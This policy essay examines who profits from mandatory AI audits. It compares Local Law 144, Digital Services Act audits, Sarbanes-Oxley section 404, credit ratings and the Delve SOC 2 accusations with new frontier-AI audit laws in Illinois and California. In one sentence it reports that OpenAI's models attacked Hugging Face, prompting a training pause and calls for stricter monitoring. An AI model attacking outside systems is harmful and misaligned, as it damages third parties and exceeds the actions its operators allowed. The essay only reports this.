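The audits were often poor. An auditor may use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and in one case the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that if all the unknown applicants belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, and a milder one reduces the figure to 28%. One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool on anything.

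The city did little to correct this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city agency responsible found one problem in 32 posted audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline never reached the agency.

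The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and its promise is already useful to firms that sell compliance services. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, on DCI's blog, Timko and Schmidt tell employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. DLA Piper suggests that employers hire outside lawyers to review their existing audits. The advice is sensible, but employers might hire these same firms to help them follow it.

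There is little sign that auditors brought about the law. Some commented on its details while the city was writing the rules, and at least one was critical. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), a paper by staff of the auditor Holistic AI, argued that the measures the city had proposed for scoring tools "cannot reliably detect bias". A firm that wanted only quick sales had no obvious reason to publish this, although a more complicated measure would also have made specialists harder to replace. Industry lobbying to weaken the law had a clearer effect. According to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, it shaped the definition of a covered tool, which is the part of the law that lets employers opt out.

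Eticas, which sells audits, has also offered to help write laws that require them. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, its founder and its lead data scientist, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), describe software the company built to help employers comply with Local Law 144, and say they want to help other cities and states draft similar laws. The company makes this offer openly, and much of its advice concerns the New York law's weaknesses. Even so, the paper is better evidence on the test's condition about action than the company's support for California's voluntary scheme.

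The public got some benefit. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city, and the researchers think the law's best effect may be that it makes employers measure what their software does. But nobody can say whether discrimination in hiring has fallen, because the law doesn't produce the data needed to tell.

### Audits of large online platforms

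Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission decides which platforms and search engines count as "very large". This closes the loophole that left auditors in New York with few customers, because a company can't avoid an audit by reinterpreting how it uses its software. The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023. Each must pay for a yearly audit of whether it has met its duties under the Act, including the duty to assess the risks that its algorithms pose to fundamental rights, elections and public health.

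According to the audit reports that platforms published in late 2024, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Holistic AI, a specialist, audited Wikipedia, but the largest platforms mostly hired the largest firms.

Terzis and colleagues had warned of this before the first reports appeared. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) already audited the accounts of nearly every large American company and had long benefited from audit laws. The founders of Deloitte and Price Waterhouse helped write Britain's Regulation of Railways Act of 1868, which required a form of bookkeeping their firms specialised in. Both firms then became leading railway auditors.

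The evidence that accountants shaped the European rules is weaker but suggestive. The Commission's detailed rules on these audits bar firms with certain conflicts of interest, such as having sold the platform consulting services on the matters under audit. The final text, unlike the draft, includes a sentence saying that these restrictions should not exclude firms that audit the platform's financial accounts. Terzis and colleagues call that sentence a clear invitation to the Big Four. Somebody presumably asked for it, but there is no way to tell from the text who did.

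The fees are hard to establish because auditors must attach their contracts to their reports but may black out confidential information before publication. Even at a guessed €2 million each, 19 audits would cost €38 million a year, less than 0.1% of EY's worldwide revenue of about $51 billion in 2024. A Big Four firm probably benefits more from the introduction to auditing algorithms than from the fees.

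Terzis and colleagues think three features of the rules could weaken the audits. The platform proposes the benchmarks that the auditor uses to judge it. An auditor with reservations about those benchmarks can still issue a "positive with comments" opinion. And if the auditor can't examine some part of the platform's conduct, it may omit that part and explain why, which could exclude the hardest questions about social harm. Google and Booking.com, by contrast, objected to the requirement that auditors reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which they thought too demanding for such a new and subjective kind of audit.

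These predictions were based on the text of the law and need testing against the reports. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, offers only a limited comparison because the Commission opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits came out. The audits can't have prompted the investigation, but they may still help officials decide where to look next. The Act also gave the public new annual reports to criticise, and the platforms, unlike New York's employers, cannot quietly withhold them.

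### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress created the most lucrative audit requirement of recent decades when it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. Section 404 of the act requires managers to assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, the procedures meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also examine these controls and give an opinion on them. Before the act, most listed companies paid for an opinion only on the accounts.

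The section gave this new work to the firm that already audited the company's accounts. A company could change auditors, but it couldn't hire a separate firm to examine its controls. *SOX Section 404 Material Weakness Disclosures and Audit Fees* (Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) studied 660 manufacturers in the first year of the requirement and found that average audit fees were 86% higher than the year before. Companies whose auditors reported a serious weakness in their controls paid 43% more than the others. Some of that difference probably reflects extra work, but it also means that auditors didn't lose money in the short term by finding a problem.

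The burden was heaviest on small companies, as Peltzman's version of Stigler's theory would predict. The US Government Accountability Office (2006) reported in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* that the smallest listed companies paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue in 2004, compared with $0.13 for the largest. Congress later permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's examination. The cost of becoming subject to the examination has also fallen. In a 2025 report, the same office found that companies paid a median of $219,000, or 13%, more in audit fees in the year they lost their exemption.

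Part of the fall came from a change in the auditing standard. The original standard made auditors test controls in great detail. In 2007 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board replaced it with one that let them concentrate on the areas of greatest risk. The average yearly cost of complying with section 404 then fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million per company, according to a 2009 survey by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Those totals include the company's own staff time as well as the auditor's fees. Congress had not changed the duty itself, so a regulator's revision of a technical standard helped save hundreds of thousands of dollars per company. Whoever writes AI audit standards will have similar power over auditors' income.

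Economists disagree about whether the benefits justified the cost. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which the requirement took effect. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had intended, but the requirement reduced the market value of small companies overall.

Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption*, which examines small companies exempt from the auditor's opinion. They estimate that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Some had weak controls that they neither disclosed nor fixed, which cost them an estimated $719 million in lost earnings. Every exempt company saved on fees but only a minority had these losses, which helps to explain why exemptions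 stay popular even when they may cost more than they save.

In 1993 the board of the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, called for companies to publish a statement on their internal controls, accompanied by an auditor's report. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required much the same thing in 2002. But the institute fought the plan to include an independent regulator of auditors in the law. Its opposition collapsed only after the WorldCom scandal, and the Senate approved the final Act by 99 votes to 0.

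The profession understandably objected to the Act, which ended its self-regulation by creating the Oversight Board. The Board inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Act also threatened a large source of income by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other work. The lead partner on each audit must now hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, chooses the auditor and sets its fee, although the company still pays.

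Accountants therefore gained from the Act even though they had not wanted all of it. They resemble Yandle's bootleggers on section 404 and the regulated industry on most of the rest. The Act probably served the public better than section 404 would have done alone, because it also provided inspectors who could check the work that earned auditors their new fees.

### Credit ratings and the value of a required certificate

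Credit rating agencies show what can happen when a law increases demand for a private judgement that nobody checks closely. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. From 1936 American regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals considered speculative. In 1975 the SEC began basing brokers' capital requirements partly on the ratings of the bonds they held, and it counted only ratings from agencies it recognised. Lawrence White (2010) recounts in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* that the SEC recognised only four more agencies over the next 25 years, and that mergers had brought the total back to three by the end of 2000.

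In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the law professor Frank Partnoy used this history to argue that rating agencies sell "regulatory licenses" as well as information. A high rating gives a borrower access to investors whom the law would otherwise keep away, and that access is valuable even if the rating tells investors nothing new. Partnoy was responding to the usual view that a rating agency depends on its reputation, so investors would abandon an inaccurate one.

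Suppose a company borrows $100 million, and a good rating cuts its interest rate by half a percentage point because it lets regulated funds buy the bonds. The rating saves the company $500,000 a year. A $100,000 fee would be worth paying even if the agency had picked the grade at random, as long as regulators kept accepting the agency's ratings. According to Partnoy, this explains how the agencies could prosper even though market prices often reflected a borrower's troubles before the ratings did.

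Before the financial crisis, Moody's made large profits from bad ratings for as long as buyers and regulators accepted them. Its revenue rose from about $600 million in 2000 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, largely because it rated complex securities built from mortgages. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

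Charging borrowers for ratings contributed to the problem. Moody's began charging borrowers instead of investors in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged borrowers, and the gap disappeared once Standard & Poor's did the same.

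In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained business, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that predicted defaults less well. More examiners can therefore lower standards when the examined company chooses among them. This weakens the case for open entry in AI auditing, at least where nobody inspects the results.

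Credit rating agencies only partly fit the role of "bootlegger", a business that supports a rule because it profits from it. In 1995 Thomas McGuire, a senior Moody's executive, publicly warned regulators against building ratings into their rules, perhaps because he feared that government use of ratings would bring government control of the agencies. A business can still earn a great deal from a legal requirement it publicly opposes.

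Congress tried to take the licence away with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. This in effect tested Partnoy's theory, because the rating agencies' income should have fallen if legal privilege had been its only source. Moody's revenue instead grew from about $2 billion in 2010 to $4.8 billion in 2019, although part of the growth came from selling data and software. Partnoy argued in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017) that investors and officials kept relying on ratings out of habit. Private contracts, pension funds' investment policies and some state and foreign rules also still referred to them.

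Partnoy's argument explains how legal privilege can keep a poor certificate selling, but once enough buyers have written the certificate into their contracts, demand may continue even after the law is repealed. The certificate in the first version of California's SB 813, which offered protection in court, would have been a similar product.

### The accusation against Delve

Customer demand alone can also give a certificate this kind of value, as it has for the SOC 2 security report. Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sold software that it promised would use AI to get companies through SOC 2 and similar checks in days instead of months. It raised $32 million in July 2025 at a valuation of $300 million. In January 2026 one of its founders told the magazine *Inc.* that it had over 1,000 customers.

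On 18 March 2026 DeepDelver, an anonymous author who claimed to be a former client, accused Delve of faking its customers' compliance and called the business "Fake Compliance as a Service" (*Delve*, 2026). Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal* that the post accused Delve of making up evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and of using "Indian certification mills" to approve reports without proper checks. DeepDelver also compared leaked SOC 2 reports for different customers and found identical wording in their descriptions of how well a security procedure worked.

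Delve denied the accusations two days later. It said that overlap between reports was normal because compliance platforms use standard sets of controls, that its templates were only starting points, and that customers were responsible for finalising their own documents. Customers could bring their own auditor or choose from a network of independent, accredited firms that other platforms also used. On 3 April the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Some observers suspected that a competitor was behind the posts.

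The accusations are anonymous and contested, but customers reacted quickly. Wispr Flow, which makes dictation software, started an internal review, found gaps between its policies and its practice, and hired one of Delve's rivals. Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, brought in an independent auditor to check its controls. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, a move one founder described as "parting ways".

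Even if every accusation against Delve were false, its description of its own business shows a conflict of interest. A client that picks an auditor from the platform's network may deal with that auditor once a year, while the auditor may depend on the platform for dozens of clients. This gives the auditor a strong reason to please the platform, whose main selling point is speed. Independence rules that cover only the relationship between auditor and client would not address this conflict.

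The accountancy profession has since addressed part of the problem. Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must let other accountants review their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the AICPA's concern about firms that produce reports in high volume through outside platforms. If a firm's reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical from client to client, the reviewer should treat the work as breaching professional standards. Peer review is a modest form of the repeat checks that worked in Gujarat. It matters for AI because the AICPA is now selling SOC 2 together with AIUC-1, and the combined certificate will be no more reliable than the firms that sign it.

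The Delve affair also suggests that voluntary audits aren't always more honest than compulsory ones. A company that buys a certificate to win customers wants one that those customers will accept, whether or not an expert would. If customers only check that a SOC 2 report exists, the quickest and cheapest supplier has an advantage until somebody exposes it.

### Why some audits paid well and others worked

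Auditors earned most where a company would lose more by skipping the audit than by buying it. An American company that skipped its section 404 audit would have broken securities law and alarmed its investors, and a borrower without a rating lost access to many lenders. A New York employer, by contrast, could decide that the audit requirement didn't cover its software and face almost no risk. Whether the audits protected anybody depended mainly on whether somebody checked the auditors and acted on what they found.

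| Requirement | Can a company avoid buying? | Who checks the auditor's work? | Who can act on a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Often, by deciding its tool is out of scope | A city agency, weakly so far | Job applicants, discrimination regulators |
| Digital Services Act | No, once the Commission has designated it | The Commission, which receives the reports | The Commission, through fines |
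| Section 404 | Only if it is small or otherwise exempt | The Oversight Board, through inspections | Investors, the SEC |
| Credit ratings before the crisis | Rarely, if it wanted regulated investors | Almost nobody until 2006 | Investors, often too late |
| SOC 2 reports | Yes, but it may lose sales | Other accountants, through peer review | Corporate customers |

On the first of these questions, the Illinois Act is closer to section 404 than to Local Law 144, because its numerical thresholds leave developers little room to argue that they are exempt. But it has no equivalent of the Oversight Board, so its audits could become as hard to avoid as credit ratings and be checked almost as little. The Act also avoids one of the advantages that section 404 gave incumbent auditors, because developers do not have to use their financial auditors for these audits.

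Sellers' political effort explains little of the difference in their income. The rating agencies and the accountants earned the most, yet a leading agency publicly opposed the use of ratings in rules, and the accountants fought much of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Eticas, which offered to help governments write hiring laws, works in the smallest market. In these cases, scandals and officials' decisions helped auditors more than lobbying did, although accountants had helped bring about section 404 by asking for it years earlier.

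A government can also keep the most important checks for itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American audit systems, including those for aircraft, radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the information was sensitive and a company's claims were expensive to verify. Aviation officials help to design the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the security evidence under official supervision. The comparison did not measure which arrangement produces better results.

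Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, particularly those that need access to a model's inner workings. They think private firms may be more efficient at auditing a company's governance and security, and at tests that only involve questioning a model, as long as the government supervises them. Accounting firms and certifiers would keep most of their potential market under that division. Evaluators such as Apollo could lose some of their most specialised work to public agencies, or do it as government contractors.

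## Whether auditors or AI developers gain more from safety rules

AI developers could earn more from safety rules than auditors could, but their gain is much less certain. An audit law creates work for auditors as soon as companies have to obey it. A developer has to pay for the audit and profits only if the law helps it in some other way, such as by weakening its competitors or making customers more trusting.

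### How developers could profit from paying for audits

The usual accusation is that large developers want to raise their rivals' costs. The R Street Institute thinks they have a strong motive because their market is so competitive. Five or six companies have taken turns in the technical lead, about ten more are close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A rule that costs a developer money can still leave it better off if:

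**profit won from weakened rivals > its own cost of complying**

Anthropic's sales had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Suppose a developer of that size spends $10 million a year on complying with a rule and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. It would break even if the rule brought in $25 million in new sales, about 0.04% of its revenue. If the rule brought in $65 million, the developer would be $16 million better off. In the middle estimate for Illinois, all the auditors together take in $6 million, and only part of that is profit. The developer's costs, profit margin and new sales are invented, but under these assumptions a tiny shift in the market is enough for a developer to gain more than the auditors do.

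OpenAI described this effect itself in 2025, when it lobbied against California's SB 53 and wrote to the governor that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". In August 2026 it asked the state to make the same law stricter by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face a month earlier, so the company had an obvious safety reason for its request. Darren Kimura, the head of AI Squared, said in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from newer companies, but that the protections might be needed anyway. His company specialises in AI control systems, so it might gain customers from the rules he was criticising.

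Rules could also increase demand for AI by making people trust it more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls strong safeguards "part of the infrastructure required for widespread adoption". This is the company's own commercial case for regulation. An audit report might reassure a hospital or bank that has hesitated to buy. But competitors too small to need an audit would also benefit from greater public trust in AI, and a bad report could drive customers away.

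Legal protection could be worth far more than either. In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) explains that, to qualify, a developer would have had to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Lehane later called OpenAI's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield, according to WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. The money saved by avoiding one $1 billion claim would pay for a thousand yearly audits at $1 million each. Illinois instead passed an audit law without the shield, although a late amendment states that the law does not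 let private citizens sue.

Developers may also want rules they can predict. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. A company that fears sudden interventions like this may prefer a regular test with published conditions, even a demanding one.

### What developers lose

The audit fee is the smallest cost. The table assumes fees of either $1 million for one audit a year or $6 million for two larger ones of the kind proposed in the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. An asterisk marks each assumed number.

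| Developer's yearly revenue | Share taken by a $1 million* bill | Share taken by a $6 million* bill |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the Illinois threshold) | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| $5 billion* | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| $65 billion (Anthropic, August 2026) | 0.0015% | 0.009% |

A developer with revenue of $65 billion a year takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Staff time and paperwork would add to the bill, but probably not enough to make it large relative to revenue. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that all compliance work under the strictest European proposal of the time would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. The organisation was arguing for stricter rules, and the estimate is three years old, so it is only a rough guide.

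Delay costs developers much more than audit fees do. If a new model would raise a $65 billion company's revenue by 10%, each week of delay costs it about $125 million in sales. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. The Illinois audit shouldn't cause such delays, since it is annual and no model has to wait for it. A law that required an examiner's approval before each release could cost a developer more in one week than 100 years of audit fees.

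Developers also have to let outsiders see their records. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists information security risks, damage to reputation and expense among the drawbacks of such reviews. The first two could be serious for a company whose model weights are worth billions of dollars. A public finding that the company had broken its own safety promises could also help people who sue it.

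A developer would lose the most from a ban on releasing a finished model. Auditors in Illinois cannot impose such a ban, but Anthropic has proposed giving the federal government that power.

### Whether audit rules shut out small rivals

The Illinois audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They have to hire auditors and give them access to company records, while smaller start-ups pay nothing. The direct effect is therefore a slight disadvantage for the incumbents.

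NetChoice opposed the law, telling legislators in its *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act Opposition Testimony* (2026) that start-ups suffer "disproportionate harm" from compliance burdens that incumbents can absorb. The American Innovators Network, a group for AI start-ups, also urged them to rethink the bill, according to SCETV's *Illinois lawmakers pass legislation on AI regulation, insurance rates*. Since the law exempts small companies, the argument that it harms start-ups has to depend on those companies growing or on legislators extending the rules.

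AI developers can grow very fast, as Anthropic did when its annualized revenue rose from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months of 2025. A rival that had just crossed the Illinois threshold would pay 0.2% of its revenue for a $1 million audit, about 130 times the share that Anthropic would pay. The burden is heavier for smaller covered companies, as the argument about raising rivals' costs predicts, but a company that can afford to train a frontier model is unlikely to leave the market over 0.2% of its revenue.

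Legislators could also lower the threshold or require the same audit in laws that cover more companies. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) suggests that the Act may mark a wider move from disclosure to outside verification. Anthropic's federal plan (2026) would cover models trained with a tenth of the computing power that the Illinois test requires. It would also cover companies with little revenue that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, including some newcomers that Illinois exempts. Such companies are not small, though, and their models could be as dangerous as an incumbent's.

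California's SB 1119, which covers companion chatbots, is a better example than the Illinois Act of a rule whose cost might hurt small rivals. In a letter to the governor, OpenAI supported the bill's key provisions, including independent audits. The summary of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) mentions yearly audits for chatbot operators but no exemption by size. If an audit cost $50,000, a chatbot company earning $2 million a year would spend 2.5% of its revenue on it, while OpenAI would hardly notice the expense. OpenAI may have supported the bill because of lawsuits and public anger over chatbots and teenagers, rather than to burden smaller rivals. The legislature had passed SB 1119 by 9 September, but the Transparency Coalition's October review of new audit laws did not list it.

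### What Anthropic and OpenAI have supported

Anthropic has asked for outside testing the longest. In 2024 it predicted that some form of third-party testing would become a legal requirement, but it wanted to experiment first because nobody knew which standards would work. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" on 10 June 2026. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wanted regulators to be able to block or reverse the release of any model that failed.

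The framework that accompanied the essay contains several terms that a company looking for an easy audit would be unlikely to suggest:

- Evaluators would publish their own reviews, and developers could restrict them only to protect confidential information.
- A government agency could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random.
- A common fund could pay evaluators, so that they didn't depend on any one developer.
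- Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.
- Complying with a federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law.

Random assignment and pooled funding appear only as options, and the federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October disappointed safety advocates. A company gives up little by publishing a wish list, so the terms it accepts in an actual bill are better evidence of what it wants.

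David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had accused Anthropic of bad faith well before the essay. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his October 2025 charge that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups. California had passed SB 53 without its audit clause a few weeks earlier, so the dispute wasn't mainly about audits. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026 and said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license American drivers. He predicted long queues of models waiting for approval.

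*A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Amodei also argued that hurting start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them buy Anthropic's products. The exemption answers the charge well, but the argument about customers is weaker, since the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are mostly different companies from those that train competing ones. Sacks had interests of his own. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) pointed out that he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles, and asked whether Anthropic was being hypocritical in warning about AI while raising billions to build it.

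Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill "throughout its process", according to Schweikert (2026) in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Anthropic says it was the first developer to support it. Its head of state policy said the law would set a baseline for "every leading AI developer". This suggests one motive, because a company that already pays for outside reviews loses less ground to its main competitors if they have to pay too.

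OpenAI's position has changed more. It fought SB 53 in 2025, yet Lehane now lists that law among those the company has supported. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI endorsed California's two auditor laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, and said it had reconsidered some bills because of the recent jump in AI's abilities. The governor signed both laws that day. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among SB 813's registered supporters in July, and OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help the bill through the legislature. Anthropic says it has advocated for the Illinois Act, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice. That list omits the two California auditor laws, but it concerns transparency rules and is not complete.

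A company can also support a law without supporting its audit requirement. New York's legislature included an audit requirement in the RAISE Act, and negotiators removed it after months of heavy industry influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they supported the RAISE Act, but we can't tell from that whether they wanted to keep the audit requirement.

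### Why technology trade groups object

Most of the industry's trade groups opposed the Illinois audit requirement. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. CCIA (2026), whose members are communications and technology firms, asked the governor to veto it and wanted the state to first study whether credible auditors existed. CTA, the consumer technology industry's association, said there weren't enough credible auditors. NetChoice warned that an audit against undefined terms such as "unreasonable" risk would become "theater".

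The complaint about vague terms is fair, and it applies to developers' promises too. The NYU centre quotes a commitment that a developer "may" seek outside advice, which no auditor could meaningfully check. The centre is less convinced by the objection that there are too few auditors, because the audits don't start until 2028 and only test whether a company follows its own framework.

In California, the Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405 on similar grounds. It also argued that a state system would interfere with the international process for writing standards, and that impact assessments would work better. Companies can usually carry out impact assessments themselves, so they would not have to pay auditors. The alliance linked its objection to AB 1018, which would require developers of automated decision tools to buy audits. The alliance's members sell software to all kinds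 of businesses and could face a much wider duty than the one in Illinois. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the alliance still opposed both auditor bills when the governor signed them.

The California Chamber of Commerce was willing to accept SB 813 with changes. It doubted the expertise of a seven-member commission and asked whether the commission's standards would go through the usual public comment and court review. It feared that voluntary standards could become binding in practice without those safeguards. TechNet opposed the bill outright, partly because legislators were also negotiating separate audit rules for chatbots, and companies might have ended up with two inconsistent systems.

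The trade groups' membership lists make it harder to treat developers and auditors as opposing camps. In August 2025 the members of the Business Software Alliance, which opposed the bill, included EY, which sells AI assessments, and OpenAI, which later endorsed the bill. Google, which would probably have to buy the Illinois audit, and Andreessen Horowitz are both partners of the Chamber of Progress, which also opposed the bill. A trade group doesn't speak for every member on every bill, but these lists are inconsistent with the idea that all the large developers wanted audits and all the small ones resisted them.

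### The two candidates compared

Large accounting firms need a separate column because their position differs so much from that of specialist auditors.

| Measure | Specialist auditors and evaluators | Large accounting firms | Large AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible yearly gain from a frontier audit law | Perhaps a few million dollars each | Similar fees, plus other work for the same clients | Tens of millions or more if rivals weaken or trust grows |
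| Gain relative to the firm's size | Large | Tiny | Small |
| Certainty | High for auditors as a group, low for any one specialist | Fairly high | Low, with a real chance of a loss |
| Political power | Little | Considerable on who may audit | Greatest, but divided |

A specialist with $5 million in yearly revenue would grow by 20% if it won one $1 million audit. Anthropic would need another $13 billion in sales to grow as much. The same audit would add 0.002% to EY's 2024 revenue of about $51 billion. Measured by relative gain, specialists clearly have the most reason to care about the law.

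The specialist firms with the most to gain from the law may not win the work. If twenty firms compete for six audits, at least fourteen get nothing. The contracts could also go to the Big Four accounting firms, which hardly need them. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported the Illinois bill, told WIRED that developers were widely expected to consider the Big Four. He thought they might also use evaluators such as METR and Transluce.

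The argument for casting auditors as the bootleggers is that they benefit more directly than developers do. An audit mandate brings them customers, much as Sunday closing laws did for Yandle's bootleggers. A developer gains only if the rules hurt its rivals more than they hurt it, the rivals' customers switch to it, and its own audit turns up nothing embarrassing.

The case that developers gain more rests on their money and influence. The R Street Institute notes that large incumbents have already paid the fixed costs of organising politically, while entrepreneurs who haven't yet entered the market have no lobbyists. In Illinois, one legislator complained that nothing in an early version of an AI bill would stop "my next-door neighbor" from acting as an auditor. Legislators then clarified who could do the audits, what the audits should include and how to protect confidential information.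 CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* says they acted on requests from Anthropic, the Secure AI Project, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency, but doesn't specify who requested which change. Anthropic, which the law would regulate, thus had a say in rules that would affect its auditors' income.

Developers also keep their power after a law passes, because they choose and pay the auditor. An auditor that lobbied successfully for the Illinois Act would still need one of perhaps six companies to hire it.

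The low price of audits weakens both arguments about motive, because a developer's support for them reveals little. If an audit costs a developer eight minutes of revenue, the developer may support it because its leaders fear a catastrophe, because it wants good publicity after a security incident, or because opposing it isn't worth the effort. There would be much stronger evidence of sincerity if a developer accepted a power to block its own models, or of insincerity if it campaigned for costly audits of small companies.

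### Where the two groups want different laws

Auditors and developers can also want the same mandate for different reasons. Yandle's theory allows for more than one bootlegger behind a rule, as when coal interests and scrubber makers could both profit from the Clean Air Act. In Illinois, auditors got guaranteed business because developers can't use their own staff for the audit. Developers got terms they could accept. They choose the auditor, which checks them mainly against promises they wrote themselves, and they can redact the published report. The framework and audit duties also don't start until 2028, a year after the law takes effect. This outcome doesn't require a bargain between the two groups, and some terms have public-interest reasons, such as protecting secrets that could help an attacker.

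Auditors' and AI developers' interests differ over how much auditing the law should require and how many states should require it. OpenAI wants states to pass similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard, a plan Lehane calls "reverse federalism". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says California, New York and Illinois have already created something close to a national framework. Amodei also preferred a uniform federal approach in 2025, but Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* now opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

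Suppose ten states each required six developers to buy a separate $1 million audit every year. Auditors would take in $60 million a year. If Congress replaced those audits with one national audit at the same price, auditors would take in $6 million and developers would save $54 million. Auditors seeking the most income would therefore lobby against the single standard that developers want, or at least for a much more expensive national audit. They have a practical reason to take a position on the *FRONTIER Act*, which would override state laws that impose new auditing duties.
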